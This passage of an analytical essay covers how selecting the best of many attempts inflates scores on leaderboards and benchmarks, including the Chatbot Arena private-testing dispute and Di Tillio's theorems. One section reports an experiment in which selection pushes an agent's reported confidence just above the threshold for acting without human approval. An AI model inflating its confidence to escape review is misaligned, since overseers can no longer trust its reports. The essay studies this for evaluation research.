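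Whether better or worse claimants game more can depend on the evaluator's standard. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models a firm that accepts everyone whose score exceeds a threshold. A firm that expects manipulation sets a higher threshold, which weakens the incentive to manipulate for unqualified people but strengthens it for qualified ones. The acceptance bar discussed earlier has a similar effect, since claimants search for a lucky result only if they have a realistic chance of meeting it. Raising the bar shifts the searching towards better claimants, so even the sign of the dependence between error and quality may change when a venue changes its standards.

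### When real differences shrink

As a field matures, real improvements become smaller and Var(T) falls, so the noise-to-signal ratio r can rise even if nobody searches harder. You and colleagues call this signal shrinkage. If all true differences shrink to half their size and the errors stay the same, Var(T) falls to a quarter and r quadruples. With Λ = 2 and r initially 1, ρ drops from 0.89 to 0.71.

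Overload also lowers ρ more when r is larger. Raising Λ from 2 to 4 lowers ρ from 0.89 to 0.80 when r is 1, but from 0.71 to 0.55 when r is 4. In the model, shrinkage has no effect as long as evaluators check everything.

As a rough indicator of shrinkage, You and colleagues suggest a benchmark's headroom, the distance between the best score so far and the maximum. They reason that less headroom leaves less space for real improvements, so the same amount of noise matters more. But noise also shrinks as scores approach the maximum. If a model answers each of n questions correctly with probability s, its score has variance s(1 − s)/n. Suppose true differences between models shrink in proportion to headroom as scores rise from 70 to 97 per cent. Var(T) then falls a hundredfold and the noise variance only about sevenfold, so r still rises by a factor of about 14.

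Many current benchmarks seem to separate the best models poorly. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on each of 60 text benchmarks with the standard error of that gap. They rated 29 as highly or very highly saturated, meaning the gap was less than about 0.6 standard errors.

The number of benchmarks counted as saturated depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimated the noise. To keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating, they treated a benchmark with n questions as if it had only √n. With 10,000 questions, this makes the standard error ten times as large as ordinary sampling would give. A two-point gap between models that score around 90 per cent then counts as high saturation, although it is nearly five standard errors when all 10,000 questions are used. When they redid the calculation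 with the full number of questions, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, but only 18 per cent stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are most saturated than about how many are.

The evidence that benchmarks saturate as they age is also weaker than the abstract suggests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, notes that Akhtar and colleagues themselves call the trend across age groups modest and not statistically significant.

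Closely bunched scores don't prove that Var(T) is small, either. Two models that both score 97 per cent may differ a great deal on harder tasks. If they do, the ceiling lowers the stronger model's score more, so error is negatively related to quality, and a harder benchmark would help reveal the difference. If the models are almost equally useful, a harder benchmark can't create an important difference between them, and evaluators need more precise measurements to detect the small one.

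Better measurement can lower r without more checking of claims. *Signal and Noise* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, compares how well a benchmark separates better models from worse ones (signal) with how much its scores vary randomly between training steps (noise). Across 30 benchmarks and 375 openly available models, benchmarks with a higher ratio of signal to noise were more reliable for decisions based on small experiments. Averaging the outputs of several checkpoints, saved versions of a model from different points in training, consistently improved results. Averaging reduces accidental noise, but a claimant who can choose among many variants will still pick the one that benefits most from the noise that remains.

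### What would falsify the model

You et al. say their theory would be "wrong or incomplete" if truth-coupling stayed high in a field where both Λ and r were high. They would take such a case as a sign that the field had found another way to keep scores tied to true value, such as strong informal habits of replication, industrial testbeds, or a culture of careful proof.

These examples make the condition hard to apply. If a testbed makes evidence more decisive, it reduces the effective effort of a check, and therefore Λ. A supporter of the theory could then reply that Λ had never been high in that field. To rule this out, researchers would need to measure Λ and r before they know how well the scores tracked true value. They would also need a measure of true value. The paper suggests using replication success, or whether a method remains competitive against later, stronger alternatives.

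The condition for falsifying the model also doesn't test the appendix on best-of-K selection. If gains are normal and everyone searches equally hard, r falls as Λ rises, and scores can track true value closely at a badly overloaded venue. Such a venue would contradict the claim that searching under pressure adds noise, but it wouldn't meet the condition because its r is low. Testing that claim requires comparing r at similar venues with different levels of overload.

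## What an evaluator can learn from a selected result

An evaluator who knows a claimant reported the best of ten attempts can require a better result to allow for the extra luck. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio and colleagues ask whether an evaluator who adjusts correctly ends up better or worse informed than one who sees a single unselected result. The answer depends on how the luck is distributed.

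### Raising the bar to match

Suppose that a method has a true effect of either zero or one unit, and that each attempt scores the true effect plus independent luck with distribution function F. The evaluator accepts any score above a cutoff, y, and sets it so that 5 per cent of worthless methods get through. By the formula for the best of K attempts, the cutoff must satisfy

F(y)^K = 0.95

A real effect raises each attempt's result by one unit, so the evaluator misses it with probability F(y − 1)^K, the chance that all K attempts fall below the cutoff y.

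If luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, the cutoff for a single attempt is 1.64, and the evaluator misses 74 per cent of real effects. For ten attempts the cutoff rises to 2.57, but the share of missed effects falls to 55 per cent. The table gives this share for five distributions of luck.

| Attempts (K) | Normal (standard deviation 1) | Logistic (scale 1) | Gumbel (scale 1) | Exponential (mean 1) | Pareto (exponent 3, minimum 1) |
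|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 87.5% | 87.0% | 86.4% | 80.2% |
| 10 | 54.8% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 91.3% |
| 100 | 32.4% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 93.6% |
| 1,000 | 14.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 94.4% |

If luck is normally distributed, an evaluator therefore benefits when claimants report the best of many attempts, provided that they all make the same number of attempts and the evaluator knows that number. With Pareto-distributed luck, the evaluator would be better off with single attempts. In that case, the test at 1,000 attempts is little better than accepting 5 per cent of methods at random, which would miss 95 per cent of real effects.

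A little algebra explains the pattern. Taking logarithms of the two probabilities gives

share of real effects missed = 0.95^R, where R = ln F(y − 1) ÷ ln F(y)

K now affects the result only through the cutoff y, which rises with more attempts. When y is high, −ln F(y) is almost the same as the chance that one attempt exceeds y, so R is roughly how many times more likely an attempt is to exceed the cutoff when there is a real effect of one unit. For normal luck, R rises from 5.9 at the cutoff for one attempt to 11.7 at the cutoff for ten, because the tail thins out faster at higher values. For Gumbel luck, −ln F(y) is e^(−y), so R is e, or about 2.72, at every cutoff, and the evaluator misses 87.0 per cent of real effects however many attempts claimants make.

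### Accuracy

Di Tillio and colleagues prove a much more general result, which doesn't depend on the 5 per cent or on an effect of one unit. They use the statistician Lehmann's concept of accuracy. One kind of report is more accurate than another if, for every cutoff the evaluator might use with the less accurate kind, some cutoff for the more accurate kind gives the same number of false positives and misses no more real effects. This must hold for any two possible effect sizes. A more accurate report then leads to better decisions on average in every problem where higher true values call for higher actions, such as larger grants or better grades.

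Theorem 1 covers a claimant who reports a single result:

- More attempts always make the report more accurate if and only if −ln F is log-concave, which means that its logarithm bends downwards. Normal and logistic luck satisfy this.
- More attempts always make it less accurate if and only if −ln F is log-convex, so that its logarithm bends upwards, as with exponential luck.

The "only if" parts allow K to take fractional values. Only luck that follows a Gumbel distribution satisfies both conditions. More attempts shift that distribution without changing its shape, and the evaluator can subtract the shift.

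When a report is true value plus luck, it is more accurate exactly when it is less dispersed, meaning that the gaps between its percentiles are smaller. The theorem therefore turns the earlier result about the spread of reports into one about the quality of decisions. It also contradicts any general claim that best-of-K selection adds noise. Unchecked reports become more informative when overload makes every claimant search harder, provided that luck is normally distributed and evaluators know K.

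Di Tillio and colleagues also argue that selection can't be harmful in both directions. If someone draws two results, tosses a coin to pick the higher or the lower, and shows it to an evaluator without saying which it is, this amounts to showing one random result. Telling the evaluator whether it is the higher or the lower can only help. Seeing the higher of two and seeing the lower of two therefore can't both be worse than seeing one at random. If luck is symmetric, the two cases mirror each other, so selecting the best can't be harmful for every decision.

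A change in variance is a poor guide to how much selection matters for a particular decision. Going from one exponential attempt to 1,000 raises the variance by 64 per cent, but the share of missed effects in the table rises by only about half a percentage point. Selection would make a more lenient evaluator miss many more effects. Exponential luck is never negative, so a single attempt with a real effect always scores at least 1. An evaluator with a cutoff of 1 therefore misses no real effects, while accepting 37 per cent of worthless methods. If the evaluator sees only the best of ten attempts and keeps the same rate of false positives, they miss 27 per cent of real effects.

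### Very large searches

As the number of attempts K grows without limit, the evaluator can learn the true value exactly if and only if the hazard rate of luck rises without limit (Theorem 3 in the paper). It does so for normal luck and for luck with a maximum size. If the hazard rate levels off, the report becomes as informative as a single attempt with Gumbel luck whose scale is one divided by the limiting hazard rate. This is why the logistic and exponential columns both approach 87.0 per cent, one from above and the other from below.

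The limit can depend on details of the tail that nobody could observe. Di Tillio and colleagues consider luck whose density is proportional to exp(−|x|^γ). The limit is full information for any γ above 1, but not for γ = 1, which is the Laplace distribution. But with γ = 1.01, the hazard rate only reaches 2 at a value of roughly 5 × 10²⁹, so a claimant would never notice the difference from the Laplace distribution.

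These theorems assume that luck has a log-concave density, which ensures that a higher score is never weaker evidence of a real effect. With Pareto luck, which violates this assumption, a higher score can be weaker evidence, because a very high score is almost as likely without the effect as with it. For a single attempt, the best rule with 5 per cent false positives accepts only scores between 2 and about 2.4. It misses 39 per cent of real effects, while a simple cutoff misses 80 per cent. For the best of ten attempts, the best rule accepts only scores between about 3.5 and 3.9 and misses 87 per cent, so selection does harm whether the evaluator uses a range or a simple cutoff. A range would also be hard to maintain, because a claimant with scores of 3.7 and 6 would report the 3.7.

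### What the unreported attempts contain

Even when selection helps, the evaluator learns much less from the best result than from seeing every attempt. If luck is normally distributed, an evaluator who sees only the best of ten results would miss 55 per cent of real effects, while one who averaged all ten would miss 6 per cent at the same rate of false positives. By this measure, the best of ten is equivalent to between two and three unselected results, and the best of 1,000 to between seven and eight.

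The theorem's favourable result for normal luck also requires a fixed number of attempts. A claimant who stops at the first score above a publication bar instead reports a random draw from the scores above that bar. Both practices push scores upwards, but Di Tillio and colleagues show that raising the bar makes reports less accurate if luck is normal or logistic.

Suppose a journal publishes only scores above 2, and claimants keep trying until they get one. A reader who wants to limit false positives among the published results to 5 per cent then needs a cutoff of 3.05, and misses 87 per cent of real effects. The number of attempts would help the reader tell real effects from false ones, but the reader doesn't see it. A claimant with a real effect needs 6.3 attempts on average to score above 2, while one with a worthless method needs 44.

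The model's conclusions for normal, logistic, Gumbel and exponential luck stay the same if claimants report their several best results instead of one. The conclusions for a single result also hold when claimants select on one measure and the evaluator sees a related one, provided that the additional noise in what the evaluator sees has a log-concave density. For example, a student might pick the exam question that looks easiest. A team that chooses its variant on private test questions and reports its score on public ones is in a similar position.

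### Attempts that evaluators fully discount

With Gumbel luck, searching doesn't help claimants as a group, but each of them still has a reason to search. Suppose again that one more unit of estimated quality is worth 1,000 times as much to a claimant as an attempt costs, and that nobody checks. As with exponential gains, the claimant then makes about 1,000 attempts, which raises the report by 6.9 units. An evaluator who understands the situation subtracts 6.9, so the claimant gets the same estimate as if everyone had made only one attempt.

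A claimant who alone stopped searching would be worse off, because the evaluator can't see how many attempts a claimant made and would still subtract 6.9. By making a single attempt, the claimant would avoid 999 others but lose 6.9 units of estimated quality, which are worth about 6,900 attempts. Di Tillio and colleagues call this a rat race in their 2018 working paper, and note that claimants would gain if they could credibly commit to not searching.

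If luck is normally distributed, the race to make more attempts has some value because it gives the evaluator a more accurate report. Whether claimants gain from this depends on the evaluator's initial attitude. In the working paper's example with two equally likely true values, better information makes acceptance more likely when the evaluator would otherwise tend to reject, and less likely when the evaluator would otherwise tend to accept.

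An evaluator with little time may even prefer selected results to unselected ones. Di Tillio and colleagues show that if reading each result takes effort and making attempts takes little enough, an evaluator can do better by asking for one result and letting the claimant search than by reading any number of unselected results. The claimant then does most of the work of producing the information. This proposition requires luck whose hazard rate rises without limit, so it doesn't hold for exponential luck.

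### When the number of attempts is unknown

All these adjustments require the evaluator to know the number of attempts, K. Not knowing K makes evaluation less accurate even when luck follows a Gumbel distribution, but how much less depends on the task. If half of the claimants make one attempt and half make 1,000, the luck in their reports has more than eight times the variance it would have if they all made the same number, which makes the true value much harder to estimate. But in the test with 5 per cent false positives, the share of missed effects rises only from 87.0 to 87.5 per cent.

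If luck is normally distributed and the mixture of claimants is the same, the evaluator needs a single cutoff of 3.71 to keep false positives at 5 per cent overall.

| | Real effects missed, K known | Real effects missed, K unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants who make one attempt | 74.0% | 99.7% |
| Claimants who make 1,000 attempts | 14.0% | 3.3% |
| All claimants | 44.0% | 51.5% |

The evaluator does 7 or 8 percentage points worse without knowing K, and the whole loss falls on those who made one attempt. Their good methods almost never pass the cutoff, while 10 per cent of the worthless methods from heavy searchers do. Overall, the evaluator still misses fewer real effects than if everyone had made one attempt, even though the reports vary three times as much. Higher gaming variance therefore doesn't always mean worse decisions. Here a strict cutoff works well for the heavy searchers.

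The evaluator could reduce the misses to about 46 per cent by also accepting scores between 1.7 and 2.5, which are typical of a single attempt with a real effect, while rejecting those between 2.5 and 3.8. But then claimants with many scores to choose from would report one from the lower range. The 2018 working paper finds that, in general, uncertainty about K can make a higher score weaker evidence than a lower one, and claimants may then hold back their best results.

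Di Tillio and colleagues consider a milder case with normally distributed luck, in which K is 1 or 2 with equal probability. The evaluator does worse than if K were known, but often better than with a single random result. The exception is an evaluator who strongly favours acceptance from the start. The published article leaves open a full account of when uncertain selection helps or hurts.

### Evaluators who suspect nothing

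An evaluator who believes that K is 1 when it is larger will accept too many worthless methods but miss fewer real effects. For some evaluators this is an improvement. The first test, with normal luck, has a cutoff of 1.64. That cutoff is best for an evaluator who gives the false-positive rate 3.14 times as much weight as the rate of missed effects, because a score of 1.64 is 3.14 times as likely with a real effect as without one. The table shows both error rates and the evaluator's total loss, which is 3.14 times the false-positive rate plus the rate of missed effects.

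| Actual attempts (K) | False positives | Real effects missed | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 74.0% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 9.8% | 54.8% | 0.85 |
| 3 | 14.3% | 40.6% | 0.85 |
| 4 | 18.5% | 30.1% | 0.88 |
| 5 | 22.6% | 22.3% | 0.93 |
| 7 | 30.2% | 12.2% | 1.07 |
| 10 | 40.1% | 5.0% | 1.31 |

Rejecting everything gives a loss of exactly 1, because the evaluator misses every real effect but has no false positives. With up to four attempts, the unsuspecting evaluator gains from the selection. With seven or more, rejecting every claim unread would be better than trusting the scores. An evaluator who knew there had been ten attempts could reduce the loss to 0.70 or less.

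The gain at small K is possible because this evaluator leans towards rejection. For worthless methods, the cutoff is far out in the tail of the distribution, so one more attempt adds few false positives. The cutoff is closer to the middle for methods with a real effect, so one more attempt adds more true positives. Di Tillio and colleagues show that with symmetric luck, the gains and losses from a second attempt cancel exactly if the evaluator is initially indifferent between accepting and rejecting. As K grows, an unsuspecting evaluator always ends up accepting nearly everything.

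### Claimants who differ in their ability to game

Claimants may also raise their scores by means other than extra attempts, and some are better at it than others. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, give each person a natural score, η, which is what the evaluator wants to know, and a gaming ability, γ. The evaluator's estimate rises by β for each extra point of the observed score x. Raising the score above η costs the claimant (x − η)²/(2mγ), where m measures how easy the score is to manipulate. One more point then costs (x − η)/(mγ), and the claimant stops when this equals β:

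x = η + mβγ

The evaluator can subtract the average amount of gaming, as with mean inflation, but not the differences between claimants. If η and γ are uncorrelated and each has a variance of one, the share of the variation in scores that comes from η is

1 ÷ (1 + m²β²)

This share is also the best value of β for an evaluator who takes the scores as given, so the evaluator and the claimants are in equilibrium when β equals this share. With m = 1, β is 0.68, and scores have a correlation of 0.83 with η. If the stakes triple, claimants game three times as much for any given β, which has the same effect as raising m to 3. The evaluator responds by lowering β to 0.40, but the correlation still drops to 0.64. Frankel and Kartik derive a more general version of this result about higher stakes in *Muddled Information*.

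An evaluator who can commit to a rule in advance should give the scores even less weight than in equilibrium. With m = 1, the best β is 0.59, which lowers the average squared error from 0.318 to 0.289 because claimants game less. The commitment is hard to keep because the scores submitted under this rule would justify a β of 0.74. Frankel and Kartik point out that competition can make commitment impossible. A bank that deliberately underuses credit scores to discourage manipulation loses out to banks that use them fully.

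Higher stakes don't always affect best-of-K selection in this way. If claimants differ only in their cost per attempt and all find it worthwhile to search, the effect depends on how luck is distributed. When luck follows a Gumbel distribution, a claimant's expected best score rises with the logarithm of the stakes divided by the cost of an attempt. Raising the stakes therefore lifts everyone's expected score equally, and someone whose attempts cost a tenth as much still scores 2.3 units higher on average. With a Pareto distribution and an exponent of 3, inflation grows roughly as the square root of the same ratio, so quadrupling the stakes doubles the gap between claimants with low and high costs. With a normal distribution, the gap slowly narrows as the stakes rise.

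## Measured inflation in leaderboards, benchmarks and automated research

Some companies made far more attempts than others on at least one important leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type in a question, read answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Companies can test unreleased models there, see the scores in private and then decide which model to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard leading up to the release of Llama 4. Google had ten and Amazon seven, while several other companies had one each.

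To get these numbers, the researchers ran a script that collected 5,864 pairs of answers between January and March 2025 and asked each anonymous model who had trained it. They found another 16 Meta variants on a separate leaderboard for models that can read images, bringing Meta's total to 43. The method is rough because it misses any variant that the script didn't encounter, and a model's answer about its origin can be wrong. Some of the Arena team's own experimental programs answered that they were ChatGPT, and one of Meta's 27 variants was identified from a single answer.

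Singh and colleagues couldn't calculate the inflation from the number of attempts because they couldn't see the private scores, and they don't know whether Meta published its highest-scoring variant. They estimated the inflation with a simulation and a small live test, but LMArena, which runs the site, disputed both. Neither side is neutral, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

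### How much luck with voters is worth

Chatbot Arena converts votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two models' scores. On the usual scale, a model that leads by d points wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning 64 per cent of the time, and a lead of ten points 51.4 per cent.

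In the simulation, a company's variants have an average score of 1,200, and the company publishes the best. According to the paper's summary, testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but according to the main text, testing 20 raises it by about 50. If scores are normally distributed, the first result requires a standard deviation of 65 points between variants and the second requires 27, so they can't both describe the same simulation.

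LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the result depends entirely on a variance the paper's authors chose arbitrarily. LMArena ran its own simulation, in which a company submits the same model many times and only the votes differ. With 50 submissions and 3,000 votes, the best score was about 11 points too high.

A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure. A vote between two equally good models is like a coin toss, so after n votes the share of wins has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. For 3,000 votes, that is 0.91 percentage points. Near 50 per cent, each percentage point of wins is worth about seven points of score, so the score's standard deviation is about 6.3 points. The best of 50 normally distributed scores is expected to be 2.25 standard deviations above the average, or 14 points. The table gives the same calculation for other cases. The calculation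 ignores ties, which would make the inflation somewhat smaller.

| Votes per variant | Standard deviation of one score | Inflation, best of 10 | Inflation, best of 27 | Inflation, best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 17 | 22 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

The number of votes therefore matters more than the number of variants. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a note in support of LMArena's reply, says that every model gets at least 3,000 votes. But a later version of LMArena's policy sets the minimum for unreleased models at 1,000, "typically more". Testing 27 identical variants with only 1,000 votes each would raise the best score by about 22 points.

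The live test is consistent with these numbers. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names, without telling the organisers, and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069, with margins of error of about 21 points each way. If these are 95 per cent intervals, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about one time in four, so the gap is unremarkable, as LMArena points out. Singh and colleagues argued that a company could still publish the higher score. Four other models scored between the two. A 17-point lead makes little difference to a user, who would prefer the higher-scoring model's answer 52 per cent of the time, but on a crowded leaderboard it can change a model's rank by several places.

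### Luck or better variants?

The answer to the dispute depends on how much of the difference in the variants' scores comes from the variants themselves and how much comes from the votes. *Feedback on Figure 7* makes this distinction and argues that helping a company find its best variant is part of a benchmark's job. LMArena likewise says, in a statement quoted by The Decoder, that it is a good thing if testing helps companies give people what they prefer.

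The earlier formula for the real share of a winning score, V ÷ (V + W), shows how much this matters. Suppose that ten variants do have scores with a standard deviation of 65 points, as a gain of 100 points would require. With 3,000 votes each, luck accounts for only 6.3 of those points, and

real share = (65² − 6.3²) ÷ 65² ≈ 0.99

so about 99 of the 100 points would remain if new visitors voted. With a standard deviation of 27 points, 94 per cent of the gain would remain. A large gain from private testing is therefore possible on Chatbot Arena, but nearly all of it would have to come from real differences in how much visitors like the variants. The gain from luck alone is closer to LMArena's 11 points than to 100.

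Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger model, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models in between. If they were equally good, a 38-point gap would arise by chance only about 3 per cent of the time, so some of the gap is probably real. However, a single pair is weak evidence of how widely 27 variants would differ.

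Even a variant that visitors really do prefer may not be more useful. People might vote for a friendly tone or a longer answer, and new votes would confirm that preference. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues trained models on different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. Raising the Arena share of the training data from zero to 70 per cent increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from similar questions, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a language model, so the result can't be carried over to votes by people. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but it doesn't rule out that companies can tune a model to the site's visitors.

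Private testing can help with such tuning, because a company sees the questions that visitors ask its variants. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, the share of questions they could collect rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent. Each attempt then provides material for improving the next one, as well as another chance of a lucky score. The model of independent attempts leaves out this improvement.

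### New rules, but still no count of attempts

Singh and colleagues called private testing an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could test as many variants as the system had room for. LMSYS (2024), the group then behind the site, did publish a policy that month restricting the public leaderboard to models that outsiders can use. But LMArena also promised to state explicitly in a future version of the policy that all companies may test multiple variants, which suggests that the original wording hadn't made this clear. That statement now appears in LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*.

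Laboratories tested different numbers of private models, even if the rules were the same for everyone. In the sample from early 2025, no academic laboratory tested any. LMArena says that large companies submit more models because they develop more, and that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than it did for OpenAI or xAI. By the calculation above, a company that tests 27 identical variants with 3,000 votes each has a 13-point advantage over one that tests a single model, whatever the reason for the difference.

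LMArena also promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the published model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. The site is now called Arena, and its current policy, last updated on 30 April 2026, is broader. Arena marks the score of any model tested before release as preliminary until the model has enough fresh votes.

How well this works depends on whether the site keeps counting the old votes. If it does, the score is roughly an average of lucky old votes and unbiased new ones. After 3,000 old and 2,000 new votes, 60 per cent of the inflation would remain, or about nine points out of 14 for the best of 50. It would take 27,000 new votes to reduce the inflation to a tenth of its original size. If the site dropped the old votes, the inflation would disappear immediately, though the score would be less precise at first.

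Singh and colleagues had also asked the site to publish the scores of all private variants permanently and to limit how many a company could test at once, for example to three. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies may still test multiple variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before testing is complete. A company can't stop the test of a public model once it has begun, and the site publishes the score. The new rules therefore reduce the effect of luck on a score after publication, but a reader still can't find out how many attempts preceded it.

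### Random seeds, settings and prompts

Much of the searching inside a laboratory is over random seeds and training settings. In an early large study of seeds, *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues trained the language model BERT hundreds of times on each of four tasks, changing only the seeds. They found results substantially better than those previously reported for the same model. They also estimated how the best score rises with the number of runs. A paper that compares a new method with a single run of BERT could therefore report a gain that BERT itself would achieve with more seeds.

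The models in that study are now very old. The scores also came from validation data, which researchers use to choose between runs, so some of the gain from a lucky seed would probably vanish on new questions. Part of the gain might be real, because a seed can produce a model that also does better on new questions. A company that publishes the trained model can rely on that part, but a researcher who claims a better training method can't, because the next person to use the method will get a different seed.

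In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) compared copies of a 410-million-parameter model that differed only in their seeds. Scores on questions from HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Challenge, three older benchmarks of everyday and scientific reasoning, varied considerably more between copies than scores on other questions. If this variation also affects a benchmark's overall score, picking the best seed would inflate results on these three benchmarks more than on less noisy ones. Haupt and colleagues didn't test this, and their models are tiny by current standards.

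They use the variation to work out how much weight a benchmark should give each question when companies respond to the weights. In the simplest case,

weight = value × improvability ÷ (improvability + risk aversion × variance)

where value is how much society gains from better performance on the question, and improvability is how far performance responds to effort. If value, improvability and risk aversion are all 1, raising the variance from 0.5 to 2 halves the weight from two thirds to one third. The reason is that a cautious company invests less in a score that may not reflect its effort.

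Their model assumes that a company accepts whatever score it gets. A company that can train ten copies and publish the best is hurt less by noise and may even benefit from it, since the expected best score rises with the variance. Noisy questions might then lead companies to make more attempts rather than put in less effort. Giving these questions less weight would help in either case, because it also reduces how much a lucky seed can raise the overall score.

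A search over prompts can also exploit a judge's stable preferences, as in the production system Wahi described. Evaluators therefore need to repeat the same measurement to remove luck and also check the result with a different measure of quality.

### Research agents that pick their best run

AI agents that do machine-learning research can make hundreds of attempts without human involvement. MLE-bench, a benchmark of such agents, uses past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. A typical agent writes many programs, scores each on validation data and submits the one with the highest score. The benchmark then scores that program on test data withheld from the agent.

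In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) compared choosing each agent's final program by validation score with choosing it by test score. Choosing by test score would have raised the share of competitions in which the agents won medals by roughly ten percentage points. The agents had often written a better program than the one they submitted, but it had a lower validation score.

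This comparison exaggerates how much the agents could gain from choosing better, because the program that scores highest on the test data is partly lucky, and nobody could have picked it without seeing the answers. The comparison also measures the improvement the agents missed, whereas inflation is the gap between the submitted program's validation score and its test score.

The likely size of that gap depends mainly on how much validation data the agent has. Suppose an agent tries 1,000 programs that are all 80 per cent accurate. With 500 validation examples, a single score has a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points, and the best of 1,000 independent scores would be about 5.8 points too high. With 50,000 examples, it would be 0.6 points too high. An agent's programs are usually variations on one another and make many of the same mistakes, so their scores are correlated. A correlation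 of 0.9 would reduce the inflation with 500 examples from 5.8 to 1.8 points.

### Selecting for confidence

Selection can also change a model's calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches its accuracy. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) consider an AI agent that reports its confidence before it acts and may act without human approval only if that confidence reaches a threshold. They predict that picking the best of N answers improves calibration when the selection rewards only accurate confidence, but worsens it when the selection also rewards passing the threshold.

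In their experiment, each answer receives the score

−(r − y)² + (w if r is at or above the threshold)

where r is the confidence, y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and w is the reward for passing. The squared difference is the Brier score, and lower values are better. With w = 0, honesty is the best policy. But if an agent has a 50 per cent chance of being right and the threshold is 0.7, raising its reported confidence to 0.7 adds only 0.2², or 0.04, to its expected Brier score, so it pays to exaggerate whenever w is above 0.04.

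Lovén and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, 100 tasks in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. They collected 32 answers to each task for each of five seeds, then selected the best of up to 32 with different values of w. They calculated confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the words it produced. Asking the model for its confidence hadn't worked, because its stated confidence was 100 per cent in 93 per cent of the selected answers.

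The table shows the average Brier scores. The first and third values follow from the changes that the paper reports.

| How the answer was chosen | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Single answer, no selection | 0.55 |
| Best of 32, no reward for passing | 0.27 |
| Best of 32, strongest reward for passing | 0.39 |
| Best of 32, correct answers unknown | 0.60 |

As predicted, the strongest reward for confidence raised the Brier score, where lower is better, by 41 per cent compared with unrewarded selection. But the score was still 30 per cent lower than for a single answer without selection, so rewarding confidence took away only part of the benefit of selection in this experiment. None of these scores is good, since an agent that always reported 50 per cent confidence would get 0.25.

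The improvement also required the selection rule to use information about which answers were correct, which is rarely available in practice. Lovén and colleagues tried a rule without that information as a control. It favoured extreme confidence, and the selected answers had an average confidence of 0.96 whatever the value of w. With a threshold of 0.7, their Brier score was 0.60, worse than for a single answer. So selection can harm calibration even without an explicit reward for passing a threshold, if the selection rule favours confident answers. A reward model that gives higher scores to a confident tone might have the same effect.

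The clearest support for the predicted mechanism is that the confidences of the selected answers bunch just above the 0.7 threshold. On tasks where the model was right less than 70 per cent of the time, 65.8 per cent of the selected answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 18.6 per cent of single answers. When one of the answers was chosen at random, the figure was 19.2 per cent, so the selection rule caused the bunching.

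Tests with two other open models led to the same verdict on all five of the paper's hypotheses. However, Lovén and colleagues disclose that they changed the tests they had fixed in advance for two of the hypotheses. The original test of the first hypothesis was for a trend in the Brier score as N grows. The new one compares different rewards at N = 32, so it doesn't show whether more attempts make calibration worse.

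### Test sets that survived heavy reuse

Thousands of researchers have tuned their models on the same test questions in the most popular benchmarks and published the versions that did best. Several studies from 2019 checked whether this had made the benchmarks unreliable and found surprisingly little damage, which suggests that picking the luckiest result is not a serious problem everywhere.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet images, and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. If the old scores had been inflated merely because researchers selected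 lucky models, the improvements from one model to the next should have shrunk on the new test sets. Instead, the improvements were larger, and the models kept nearly the same order.

The size of the test set supports this explanation. The usual ImageNet test has 50,000 images, so the accuracy of a model that gets 75 per cent right has a standard deviation of only 0.19 points. Even the best score among 1,000 independent and equally good models would be only 0.6 points too high, so luck of this kind can't explain a drop of 11 points.

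Kaggle competitions provide a more direct test because they allow a comparison that the Chatbot Arena dispute lacks, between a selected score and a held-out one. During a competition, participants can submit repeatedly and see their rank on one part of the test data. The final ranking uses another part that they haven't seen. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two rankings in more than 100 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

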